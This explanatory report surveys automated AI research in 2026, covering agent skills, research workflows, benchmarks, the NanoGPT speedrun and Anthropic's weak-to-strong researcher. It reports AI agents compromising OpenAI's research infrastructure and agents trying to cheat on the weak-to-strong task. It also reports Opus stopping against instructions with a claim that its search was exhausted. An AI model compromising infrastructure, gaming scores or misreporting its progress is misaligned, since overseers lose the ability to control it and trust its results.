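In the September 2026 post that announced its "automated research intern", OpenAI also applied Epoch's categories to its own records. Most of the intern's well-defined tasks would fall under Epoch's "Build" and "Run" categories, and people would still make the decisions. The automated AI researcher that OpenAI aims to have by March 2028 would need to make more of those decisions itself.

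OpenAI sorted the tokens that its coding agents produced. A token is a word or a piece of one, so this measures how much agents wrote for each kind of task. The amount grew in every category between January and August. 龙, in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, reports the largest increases in average daily output per researcher:

| Kind of work | Increase in tokens per researcher per day |
|---|---|
| Research and infrastructure code | 198,200 |
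| Technical help and review | 158,800 |
| Launching, monitoring and debugging runs | 133,100 |

Code was already the largest category in January, and it grew more than any other single category. But technical help and looking after runs together grew about one and a half times as much as code, so agents were doing a wider range of work as well as more of it.

Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. These declines are good evidence that agents do useful troubleshooting, because researchers would presumably have gone back to their colleagues if the agents had been no help.

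High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, perhaps because they plan badly, because researchers prefer to keep planning for themselves, or just because planning takes few words. A decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, whereas the project's code may run to thousands of lines. Even if agents made every decision at OpenAI, "Decide" might still account for a small share of the tokens.

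A token count is a poor measure of importance. That summer, a handful of decisions that could have been written on one page redirected a large part of OpenAI's computing. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. On August 7, OpenAI tightened security further for its Astra model, which showed early signs of critical hacking ability. Over the next week, the computing power that went to Astra-class models in these workloads fell by another 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss.

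OpenAI also tried to measure whether agents succeed at what researchers ask of them. It used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. But agents needed more steering on harder tasks, and people stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The success rates therefore include many tasks that agents completed with human help.

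The September success rates also exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. This avoids guessing, but it probably removes much open-ended research, where it may take months to learn whether a short piece of work was useful. The rates are best read as results for fairly well-specified tasks.

The most widely quoted figure in the post was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" from agents for each day that people work. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains that this is wrong because the figure measures running time. Agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours, often in parallel, for every eight hours of human work. Running time counts toward the total whether or not the agent makes progress.

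The average is an imperfect measure even of use, because use varies widely among researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Heavy users may account for much of the 3.1 average. The growth is still striking, because total agent running time was lower than total human working time before June.

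OpenAI is fairly cautious about interpreting its figures. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but its supply of computing had also grown a great deal. It counts everyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its figures miss some agent use. The company says the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to connect to research progress. It expects overall progress to be slower than these figures might suggest, partly because people will spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

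### What a list of tasks leaves out

Rating tasks one at a time gives little information about how well they fit together. Suppose an agent does each of the ten tasks in the arithmetic project correctly 95% of the time, the errors are independent, and nobody catches them. The whole project would then be correct about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Tests and second attempts would raise that figure, but someone has to notice when a second attempt is needed.

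One of Owen's interviewees gave the example of a researcher who asks an agent to implement and test a method from a paper. If the agent reports that the method failed, the researcher has to work out whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. A researcher who had written the code would have a better idea. Automating "Build" can therefore make "Analyze" harder, and Owen lists researchers' need to know implementation details among the things that might hold automation back.

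Being able to do the tasks is also different from being able to hold the job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher tried AI on pieces of his own work. When he had it move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and Epoch's website, it transferred some of the text but handled the footnotes badly. He gave AI a 50% chance of completing the whole transfer by mid-2028, but said his forecasts for individual tasks did not mean he expected to lose his job by early 2029.

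Epoch AI accepts that a task list is not enough, because even with a perfect list, someone would still have to measure how well AI does each task. It wants the list to supplement benchmarks, surveys of researchers and records of how they use AI. None of these directly measures whether the results of separate tasks fit together, which is best tested by giving an agent a whole project.

Automation also creates tasks that no earlier list included. More of OpenAI's researchers now run four or more agents at once, and they have to divide up the work, compare the results and decide which ones to trust. The increase in code alone is 198,200 tokens per researcher per day, which is longer than most novels. Nobody can read that much carefully every day, so someone has to invent ways to check code without reading all of it.

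Epoch expects such changes and intends the list to grow, but it also expects some existing tasks to disappear. For example, a person needs to write a memo summarizing the main findings, but AI systems may have other ways of passing information to each other. Revising the list makes it more accurate but harder to use for forecasting, because a rise from 40% to 50% of tasks means little if the tasks have changed in between. Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem when people start buying different things. Rating the old and new lists in the same year, as those statisticians sometimes do, would allow the two series to be joined.

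A harder problem for these ratings is that AI may not do research the way people do. People choose experiments carefully, partly because their time is scarce. A company with thousands of agents might instead test every plausible change to a training recipe on small models and keep whatever worked. The rating for choosing hypotheses could then stay at 1 while the company found improvements faster than ever. Anyone waiting for high ratings across the whole list would notice the faster progress too late. Denain and colleagues concede that a list of human workflows could "completely miss the action" in that case and would at least need updating. They also note that an intelligence explosion could start well before AI does every task, since AI would already be giving researchers a lot of help.

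The list also identifies tasks without explaining how to do them. For example, Epoch's description of monitoring a training run includes returning it to a healthy state when something goes wrong. An agent doing this still has to know which saved copy of the model to restore, what to change before restarting, and how long to wait before deciding that the repair has worked.

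## Writing research methods down as skills and workflows

An engineer who knows how to rescue a failed training run can write much of that knowledge down as a skill. Anthropic published the now-standard file format for skills in October 2025, and people adopted it quickly. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public collections, though they may have counted some more than once. The median instruction file among the skills they downloaded had about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two printed pages.

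### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that gives the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, templates, reference documents and worked examples. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) defines a tool as a single action that an agent can call, such as a shell command. An agent may need many tools to follow one skill.

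An agent with hundreds of skills can't read them all before every task, so the harness first shows the model only their names and descriptions. When a description fits the task, the agent opens the full instructions, then any scripts and reference documents it needs. Designers call this progressive disclosure. The description matters because an agent that doesn't recognise a skill as relevant never reads the rest. The description in Orchestra Research's *Autoresearch*, a skill for running whole AI research projects, ends with a list of occasions for using it, such as starting a new project.

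A team might write this invented skill for testing changes to its training recipe:

```
name: compare-training-runs
description: Compares a proposed change to the training recipe with
  the current recipe. Use before adopting any change.

1. Confirm that the two versions of the code differ only in the
   proposed change.
2. Find the best learning rate for each version, with 8 trials each.
3. Train each version 5 times on the same budget, changing only the
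   random starting point.
4. Run compare.py on the held-out errors. It prints the gap between
   the two averages and the standard error of that gap.
5. Check that the current recipe is within 1% of its last recorded
   error. If it is not, stop and find out why.
6. Recommend the change only if it lowers the average error by more
   than two standard errors.
```

The script in step 4 calculates

SE = √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

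where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of errors and n is the number of runs in each set. Suppose the current recipe averages 2.412 and the new one 2.404, both with a standard deviation of 0.005. The standard error is about 0.0032. The gap of 0.008 is 2.5 times as large, so the agent recommends the change.

The skill leaves several judgements to whoever follows it. Step 3 requires "the same budget" but doesn't specify whether that means training steps or hours. If each training step takes 10% longer under the new recipe, the current recipe could complete 10% more steps in the same time, and its error might fall to 2.403, which would make the change look worthless. Eight trials in step 2 may be enough for a recipe with one sensitive setting but far too few for one with three. The held-out data may be web text when the company cares most about code. Even a real improvement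 of 0.3% may not justify more complicated software.

Experienced researchers settle such points without noticing, which is the kind of tacit knowledge Polanyi described. The skill's author can add a sentence about each point once somebody raises it, but every addition makes the skill longer and more specific to one team's circumstances. In tests so far, very long skills have helped agents much less than short ones.

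### Fixed workflows, free agents and mixtures

In a fixed workflow, the designer decides in advance the order in which an agent uses its skills. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) describes Scholar-skill, an add-on for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The add-on takes a social science project through 18 phases using 26 skills, with five hard stops for matters such as data safety and ethics. The main argument for this design is that it makes oversight easier. Every project goes through the same checks in the same order, so a supervisor knows where to look and can easily compare two projects. The design works badly when a late result suggests that the original question was wrong, because going back would mean abandoning the order.

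In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. They prescribed no workflow, because they thought workflows designed by people often constrain agents needlessly, and the agents outperformed human researchers. This is good evidence that agents can manage without a prescribed workflow when a single score shows whether an idea worked, but many research projects have no such score.

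Orchestra Research's skill allows almost as much freedom but organizes the work into two loops and adds a few firm rules. In the inner loop, the agent picks a hypothesis, writes down what it will change and what it expects, runs the experiment, checks that the baseline behaves normally and records the result. It must save the plan in a version history before it runs anything, which leaves evidence that it made the prediction beforehand. It labels anything outside the plan "exploratory". After five to ten experiments, or when progress stalls, the agent moves to the outer loop, where it reviews the results, looks for an explanation and decides whether to go deeper, broaden the study, change the question or conclude. For technical work, it uses other skills in the same library, such as those on post-training and evaluation.

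The inner loop is a procedure, much like the invented skill above. The outer loop is closer to a list of decisions that a researcher has to make. For example, the agent should change the question if "something more interesting appeared", but the file includes no test of what is interesting. A model with poor taste could therefore follow every instruction and still spend a month on a dull question.

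*Spark-to-Paper* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen skills that run inside a coding agent and turn an idea into a complete paper. The stages run in a fixed order (planning, citations, writing, refinement, review, figures and assembly), but the agent decides how to do the work within each one. Scripts handle anything with an explicit rule, such as checking that a citation exists, and the model handles judgements, such as whether the evidence supports a claim.

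The agent runs experiments last, after writing a full draft. The draft contains the planned result tables with empty cells, so the agent has to decide what evidence it needs before it sees any. After running the experiments, it goes back through the paper and keeps, weakens or removes each claim. If the results repeatedly fail to support the original idea, Qian and colleagues let the agent revise the same project for up to seven cycles. It then writes a failure report and starts again with a different idea. Orchestra Research instead instructs the agent never to stop, and relies on it to notice when an idea is no longer worth pursuing. A cap will sometimes end a project that would have worked on the eighth attempt, but it also limits how much work goes into a bad idea.

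To test their checks, Qian and colleagues planted 36 unsupported claims in the source material. Writing the draft in one pass caught 5. The number caught rose to 25 with checks at each stage, 29 when the agent also reviewed its own edits, and 33 with a hostile review of the whole manuscript as well. A full paper cost about $8 and took just over three hours. The experiment varied only the amount of checking, so it can't show whether the fixed order helps.

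### Keeping a record of dead ends

A failure report is unusual because researchers normally publish only what worked. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) measured what this leaves out. Experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. Failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the spending across 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. An agent that starts from the published result may have to repeat many of those failures.

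Liu and colleagues propose replacing the research paper with an Agent-Native Research Artifact, a folder with four layers. These hold the claims and reasoning, the code and its settings, the raw results, and a branching record of questions, decisions, experiments and dead ends. The entry for each dead end gives the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. Researchers rarely keep such records by hand, so *Agent-Native Research Artifacts* describes a skill that fills them in from ordinary work sessions with an agent, along with skills for converting old papers and checking the finished folder.

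Agents answered 93.7% of questions about a project correctly with these folders, compared with 72.4% when they had the paper and its code. On questions about what had failed, they answered 81.4% correctly with the folders and 15.7% with the paper and code. They also reproduced more of the published work with the folders, 64.4% compared with 57.4%. However, Liu and colleagues built the folders partly from the experts' list of requirements and then used the same list to grade the reproductions. The results show that agents benefit when someone writes down the missing details, but they are weaker evidence about whether four layers are the best way to record them.

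In another experiment, agents had up to eight hours to beat a reference solution on each of five RE-Bench tasks. One agent had the record of dead ends and the other had a conventional write-up. The agent with the record made a useful start sooner on all five tasks. On one task, after nine minutes, it adopted an approach that the other agent found only after six and a half hours. On another, the agent without the record tried a method, saw it fail, and tried it again five and a half hours later.

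But the agent without the record did better on two of the tasks. On one, it compressed the input using a method that wasn't in the record, while the other agent kept to the recorded suggestions. When Liu and colleagues repeated those two tasks with an older, weaker model, the agent with the record did better on both. Notes that help one model may therefore make its successor perform worse, which is a problem for any company that wants to use each model's experience to improve the next. Liu and colleagues suggest marking each entry with the kind of model that produced it.

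Such records might also help people. *Atlas* (2026) reports that researchers struggle to work out which directions an agent pursued or abandoned, which can make them less willing to delegate. But *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that experts may find long agent logs unreadable, and relying on the logs would then weaken human oversight.

### Do skills make agents better?

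Li and colleagues ran the largest published comparison of how models perform with and without skills. They collected 87 tasks in eight fields and used a script to check the answer to each task. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times without skills and three times with skills that people had written for that kind of problem. The skills could not contain the answer. The average success rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them.

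Since an agent that already does well has less room to improve, Li and colleagues also calculated what share of the remaining failures the skills removed:

g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p₀ is the success rate without skills and p₁ the rate with them. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, went from 46.8% to 66.5%, so g is 0.197/0.532, or 37%. The average across all combinations was 25.5%.

These figures probably overstate the benefit for ordinary work, because the designers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They may overstate it further for AI research. The gain was 28.8 percentage points on natural science tasks but only 11.6 on software engineering and 9.7 on mathematics, probably because models already know those two fields well. Compact skills brought a gain of 19 points and the most exhaustive ones 0.7, but the two kinds were used on different tasks,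 so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

Skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, often by prescribing a single heavyweight method with no simpler fallback. *The Regression Tax* (2026) examined this kind of harm in nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks. Sometimes a skill's description changed the behavior of an agent that never opened the skill. In other cases, the agent followed the procedure but misread its inputs, or skipped checks it would otherwise have made. Skipped checks are especially worrying in research, where bugs can produce no error message.

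Skills that agents wrote for themselves did much worse than the ones people wrote. Li and colleagues asked three agents to write their own before starting each task:

| Agent | Change with human-written skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

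Some agents never found the skills they had written, some had too little effort left for the task after writing them, and some followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that these agents wrote the skills after seeing the task and used them immediately. The result therefore provides little evidence about skills that a model writes in advance for reuse.

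In an experiment from July 2026, a model wrote one reusable skill for each of four stages of data-science work: preparing data, extracting it, analysing it and reporting. Across 56 tasks, nine model configurations and 7,560 runs, neither the full skills nor versions with parts removed did significantly better than the task description alone. All the versions scored within 1.2 points of each other. In another 1,512 runs, the skills did about as well as irrelevant text of the same length and format.

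*SkillCenter* (2026) also used irrelevant skills as a placebo. Skills that a keyword search picked from a large library never beat the placebo. The right skill made a decisive difference, but only when the model lacked the knowledge it contained. This probably explains much of the failure of self-written skills, since a model writing from memory can only write down what it already knows. These results also mean that a large library helps little if agents can't find the right skill in it. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance dropped substantially once agents had to choose which skills to load, with unsuitable ones mixed in from a collection of 34,000.

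Models write better skills when they have something to learn from. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) extracts skills from material that people made, and agents scored 56.8% with them and 45.0% without. *Skill∞* (2026) starts from a generic draft and improves it automatically. Its skills reached 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills that models wrote without this process. Scores from different papers are harder to compare because the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes. So models can write useful procedures, and even better ones than people do, but apparently not just by thinking about the task beforehand.

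### Tests on machine-learning research

Few of these tests involve research. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), for example, presents a library of 163 skills for scientific work without testing whether they improve that work. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Automating ML for Science*. They gave agents 12 hours and eight graphics chips to improve on the best published model for each of 20 scientific benchmarks. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published results by an average of 10.4%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 by 4.4%.

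The agents treated standard techniques as creative breakthroughs, left chips idle, and after an early success often spent the remaining hours making small adjustments to it. Zhong and colleagues wrote a short skill to counter each problem. The first had the agent search the literature and adopt the persona of a "crazy research scientist" who despises routine tuning. The second covered how to run experiments efficiently and give more computing power to the ambitious ones. The third interrupted the agent every hour with questions, such as whether an expert in the field would be interested in what it was trying. Average improvement rose to 20.1% for Opus and 8.1% for Codex.

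A few very large gains account for much of that. The median improvement for Opus rose less, from 5.6% to 8.5%. Opus's largest final improvement over the published model was on a power-grid benchmark, where it redesigned the training around the physical laws of circuits and went from 64.4% to 91.0%. With the same skills, Codex went from 4.6% better than the published model to 12.8% worse. Zhong and colleagues developed the skills mainly for Claude, so a skill that works well with one model may need rewriting for another.

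The three skills contain no scientific knowledge. They make the agent regularly question what it is doing, much as a good supervisor might ask a student why they are still adjusting the learning rate. Their results are the best evidence for a mixed design, in which the agent freely chooses its experiments but has to reconsider them on a schedule. The results also suggest that people can write down a little research taste as questions, though on most of the benchmarks the gains were small and came from routine engineering.

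### Skills that agents revise from experience

The idea of an agent that builds its own library of skills goes back to Voyager, a 2023 system by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues that played Minecraft. Voyager wrote each new skill as a small program and kept it only after a second model call checked the state of the game and confirmed that the program had worked. It could then combine saved programs to do harder tasks.

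Most later systems also store lessons in words. Contextual experience replay (2025) gives an agent summaries of its past attempts. *Skill1* (2026) trains a model to choose, use and write skills at the same time, and the model's success rate fell from 97.5% to 80.9% without its skill library. In *SkillOps* (2026), a separate process repairs, merges and retires skills much as programmers maintain software, and the success rate fell from 79.5% to 71.9% without this process. Some agents also rewrite their harness, but skills are easier to change because they are mostly text.

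The most relevant experiment for AI research is by Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*. Their agent made up to 100 attempts at each of ten machine-learning competitions and 50 attempts at each of 50 programs for graphics chips. After each attempt it received a score and could write down lessons for later ones. Keeping a library of lessons improved results by 2.1% on average. Tam and colleagues then changed one part of the agent's memory at a time:

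| Change to the agent's memory | Further average gain |
|---|---|
| Delete lessons that the agent has not chosen for five attempts in a row | 4.1% |
| Turn successful lessons into permanent rules | 3.0% |
| Merge similar lessons | 2.2% |
| Keep a short summary of every attempt, with the full record available | 8.6% |

A plain record of what happened helped twice as much as the best way of managing lessons, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that recorded failures help a later agent start faster. Stronger models also relied less on lessons. GPT-6 Sol, the strongest of the three, consulted about one lesson every two attempts, while the weakest consulted six or seven per attempt and gained more from managing them.

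Without deletion, the weakest model ended a typical competition with 312 lessons in its library, many of them overlapping, compared with 31 when deletion was used. Merging lessons reduces overlap but can lose the useful part. In one run, the agent noted that a particular line of code needed one more closing parenthesis. Successive merges turned this into general advice about balancing parentheses. When the same error came back at attempt 79, the agent read the general advice at attempt 80, left the faulty line unchanged and failed again.

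Permanent rules can become outdated. In one competition, the agent made a lesson about tuning a method called LightGBM a permanent rule at attempt 15. It switched to a neural network at attempt 30, and the network produced every record from then on, but the LightGBM rule stayed in the agent's instructions. Each task also began with an empty library, so the experiment doesn't test whether lessons from one project help with the next. A company would want that benefit most, and outdated lessons would probably be more common when they are carried between projects.

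A lesson can also be wrong from the start. Tam and colleagues let a lesson become a permanent rule after it had contributed to a single improvement, which may have been luck. The invented skill for comparing training runs has the same weakness. With five runs on each side, a worthless change passes step 6 about 4% of the time, so an agent that tests 20 worthless changes has a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) of recommending at least one. If it records that change as a general rule, every later experiment will include it in both recipes, and no comparison will test it again. Repeating each successful comparison with new random starting points would cut the chance to about 3%. That takes ten more training runs for each apparent success, which is little compute for small models but too much for full-sized ones.

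## Running experiments against a fixed score

An agent that can compare two versions of a training recipe can do so hundreds of times in a row, keeping whichever version scores better and building the next change on it. Most of the well-known demonstrations of automated AI research work this way. Someone fixes the score in advance, and the agent decides what to try. In outline:

```
best = starting code
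best_score = average score of best over several runs

repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = best plus a change that the agent proposes
    score = result of one run of candidate
    if score is higher than best_score:
        score = average over several new runs of candidate
        if score beats best_score by more than chance would explain:
            best = candidate
            best_score = score
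    write the change and its score in the notes
```

The new runs filter out lucky results, as repeating each successful comparison would for the invented skill. If the score of a single run varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the luckiest of 100 worthless changes will typically look about 1.25% better than the current version. If that change were kept, later changes would also have to beat its inflated score.

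### How long to run each trial, and which versions to keep

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built in early 2026, is close to the simplest form of the loop. One agent edits one file, which holds the model's design and training settings, and tries to lower one number, the model's error in predicting held-out text. Every trial trains for exactly five minutes, because a version that trained for 10 minutes would be hard to compare with one that trained for 45 (techntrek, 2026). The limit allows about 12 trials an hour, but a change that helps only in longer runs won't improve the score.

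Karpathy left the agent running for two days. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. That is about half a percent per improvement on average, and 97% of the experiments found no improvement. A person would find that discouraging, but each failed experiment took only five minutes.

The loop above is greedy, meaning it builds only on the best version so far. It can get stuck, because some changes help only in combination and look harmful on their own. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, instead keeps a population of programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes as code that scores every candidate. In each round, AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs,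 has a language model alter them, runs the new versions and stores them with their scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection.

A population of programs can still fill up with near-copies of one early success. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve guards against this by dividing its programs into "islands" that evolve largely apart. Branching uses much of the computing on versions that are not currently the best, and a search may take thousands of rounds.

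Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports two improvements that the AlphaEvolve system found and Google uses. One is a rule for scheduling work in data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing. The other is a 23% speedup of an important piece of Gemini's code, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The last two figures imply that this piece took up only about a twentieth of training time, so further work on it can't save much more. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a small case of a model helping to train its successors. As with the learning-rate schedule in the first section, though, a shorter training run does not by itself make the next model better at finding such improvements.

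A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Improvements in daily use are better evidence than benchmark scores, but Google chose which successes to publish, so these examples give little indication of how often the system fails.

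### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a better idea of how agents compare with people. Contestants train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a set error on held-out text, as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the contest's history in April and found that 36 contributors had set 77 records since May 2024, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One of their inventions was Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) that developers of large models such as Kimi K2 later adopted.

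Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep idea, though most of the recent human records didn't either. One agent did find that the code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran larger experiments on a track of the contest where contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings and are scored on the number of training steps. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in May. Opus got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

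This victory over people depended partly on human work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* reports that the best public record was 3,225 when the experiment began, so most of the progress in those weeks came from human contestants, whose work the agents were reading. In one phase, the harness required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents, but sometimes to restart one or point out a broken rule. Opus repeatedly stopped with a message that its search was exhausted, despite instructions to continue.

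For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, the company cut off internet access and made 153 runs with 18 models. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the best human entry by then claimed 2,600. Some of the results were:

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
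| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

In August, GPT-5.5 did far worse than it had in May, when it could read other people's methods, but its August run was also much shorter. Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap in its first day and another 41% over the following week, so its progress had slowed but had not stopped.

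To claim a record, a model had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random starting points and beat the target error by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models had similar ideas, none of them fundamentally new. The models differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run, or mistook their own bugs for evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique that way. Stronger models repeated borderline results, removed parts of the recipe that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried combining two changes that each made results worse alone, which a strictly greedy loop would never do.

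These habits are part of research taste, and the August runs are fairly good evidence that stronger models have more of them, at least when trials are quick and the score is clear.

### Why some gains are 52-fold and others 1%

Models have made much larger gains in Anthropic's repeated exercise of speeding up training code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The rise from 3 to 52 shows that the models improved a lot, but the original code must have been very inefficient to allow a 52-fold speedup. The human estimate also covers only a working day, and a person might achieve much more in a month.

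In July, METR (2026) had agents try to speed up code with much less waste left to remove, starting from the speedrun's 78th record of 85.56 seconds. Six models each had up to five days and $10,000, including computing costs. All six appeared to make progress, but when METR reran their versions, the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made a real gain of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

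The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly half of that. Some of the other changes fitted the target error so closely that they would probably fail elsewhere. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly permutations of a few settings. But the change the maintainer liked best was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step of the program.

METR uses these results to estimate what it calls an expenditure horizon. If A(*x*) is the improvement that *x* dollars buys from an agent, and H(*x*) the improvement that the same money buys from people, the horizon is the budget *x*\* at which

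A(*x*\*) = H(*x*\*)

The horizon is the budget below which the agent gives better value and above which people do. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, which gives a horizon of $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The dollar figures are shaky, because if people could do the work for $1,000 per 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be only $120. In both cases, people pull ahead as budgets grow.

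The two contestants had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all of theirs. One said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents spent most of their money running experiments, partly because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips.

The same pattern appeared in 2024 on the seven tasks of RE-Bench. Agents beat human experts when both had two hours, but people scored about twice as high when both had 32 hours. MLE-Bench, also from that period, tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a data-science website. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classifies both benchmarks as tests with an automatic score. The early results on both describe models that are long out of date, and the August speedrun is probably a better guide to recent ones. METR's July runs did not include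 Fable 5 or Opus 5, the two strongest models in the speedrun, so the point at which people start to outscore agents may already have moved.

### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

Speeding up existing code is a narrow kind of research. Wen and colleagues had their agents work on a broader question, how much a strong model can learn from a weaker one that makes mistakes. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are, and the weak model in the experiment stands in for those people.

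The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong one, Qwen3-4B-Base, had about eight times as many parameters. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The weak model labelled the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model had to learn from those labels. The weak model's own performance is the floor. The ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

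PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 60% accuracy and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 64.6% recovers 4.6 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.23, while one that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. If the strong model scores lower than its teacher, the PGR is negative.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for a junior researcher, the humans' 14 eight-hour days would cost $16,800. However, the researchers were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones, so 0.23 is a low estimate of what people could do.

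Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One was to train the strong model first on the half of the examples the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. That alone reached 0.68. Other ideas combined multiple statistical techniques, and several came from directions Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

People chose the problem, the models and the score. They prepared the data, hid the correct answers, and provided working code for training and for the earlier methods. They also gave the agents a forum for sharing findings, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored nearly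 three times as high as the people had.

More detailed guidance did harm in development runs. A fixed workflow made agents go straight from a plan to full training, even when a small test could have shown that the premise was false. A long list of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand also worked badly, because many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed. Wen and colleagues are also sceptical of evolutionary search, because a system that receives only scores may drop a good idea when one bad setting ruined the run, whereas an agent that reads the training log can find and fix the setting. They did not test these comparisons at full scale.

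The 0.97 probably overstates how well the winning method works, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so the test data effectively became practice data. They also tried to cheat, and Anthropic disqualified the attempts it caught. On new data, which gives a fairer test, the best method with retuned settings recovered 0.94 of the gap on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The 0.47 was still about twice what the best human-tuned method achieved. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

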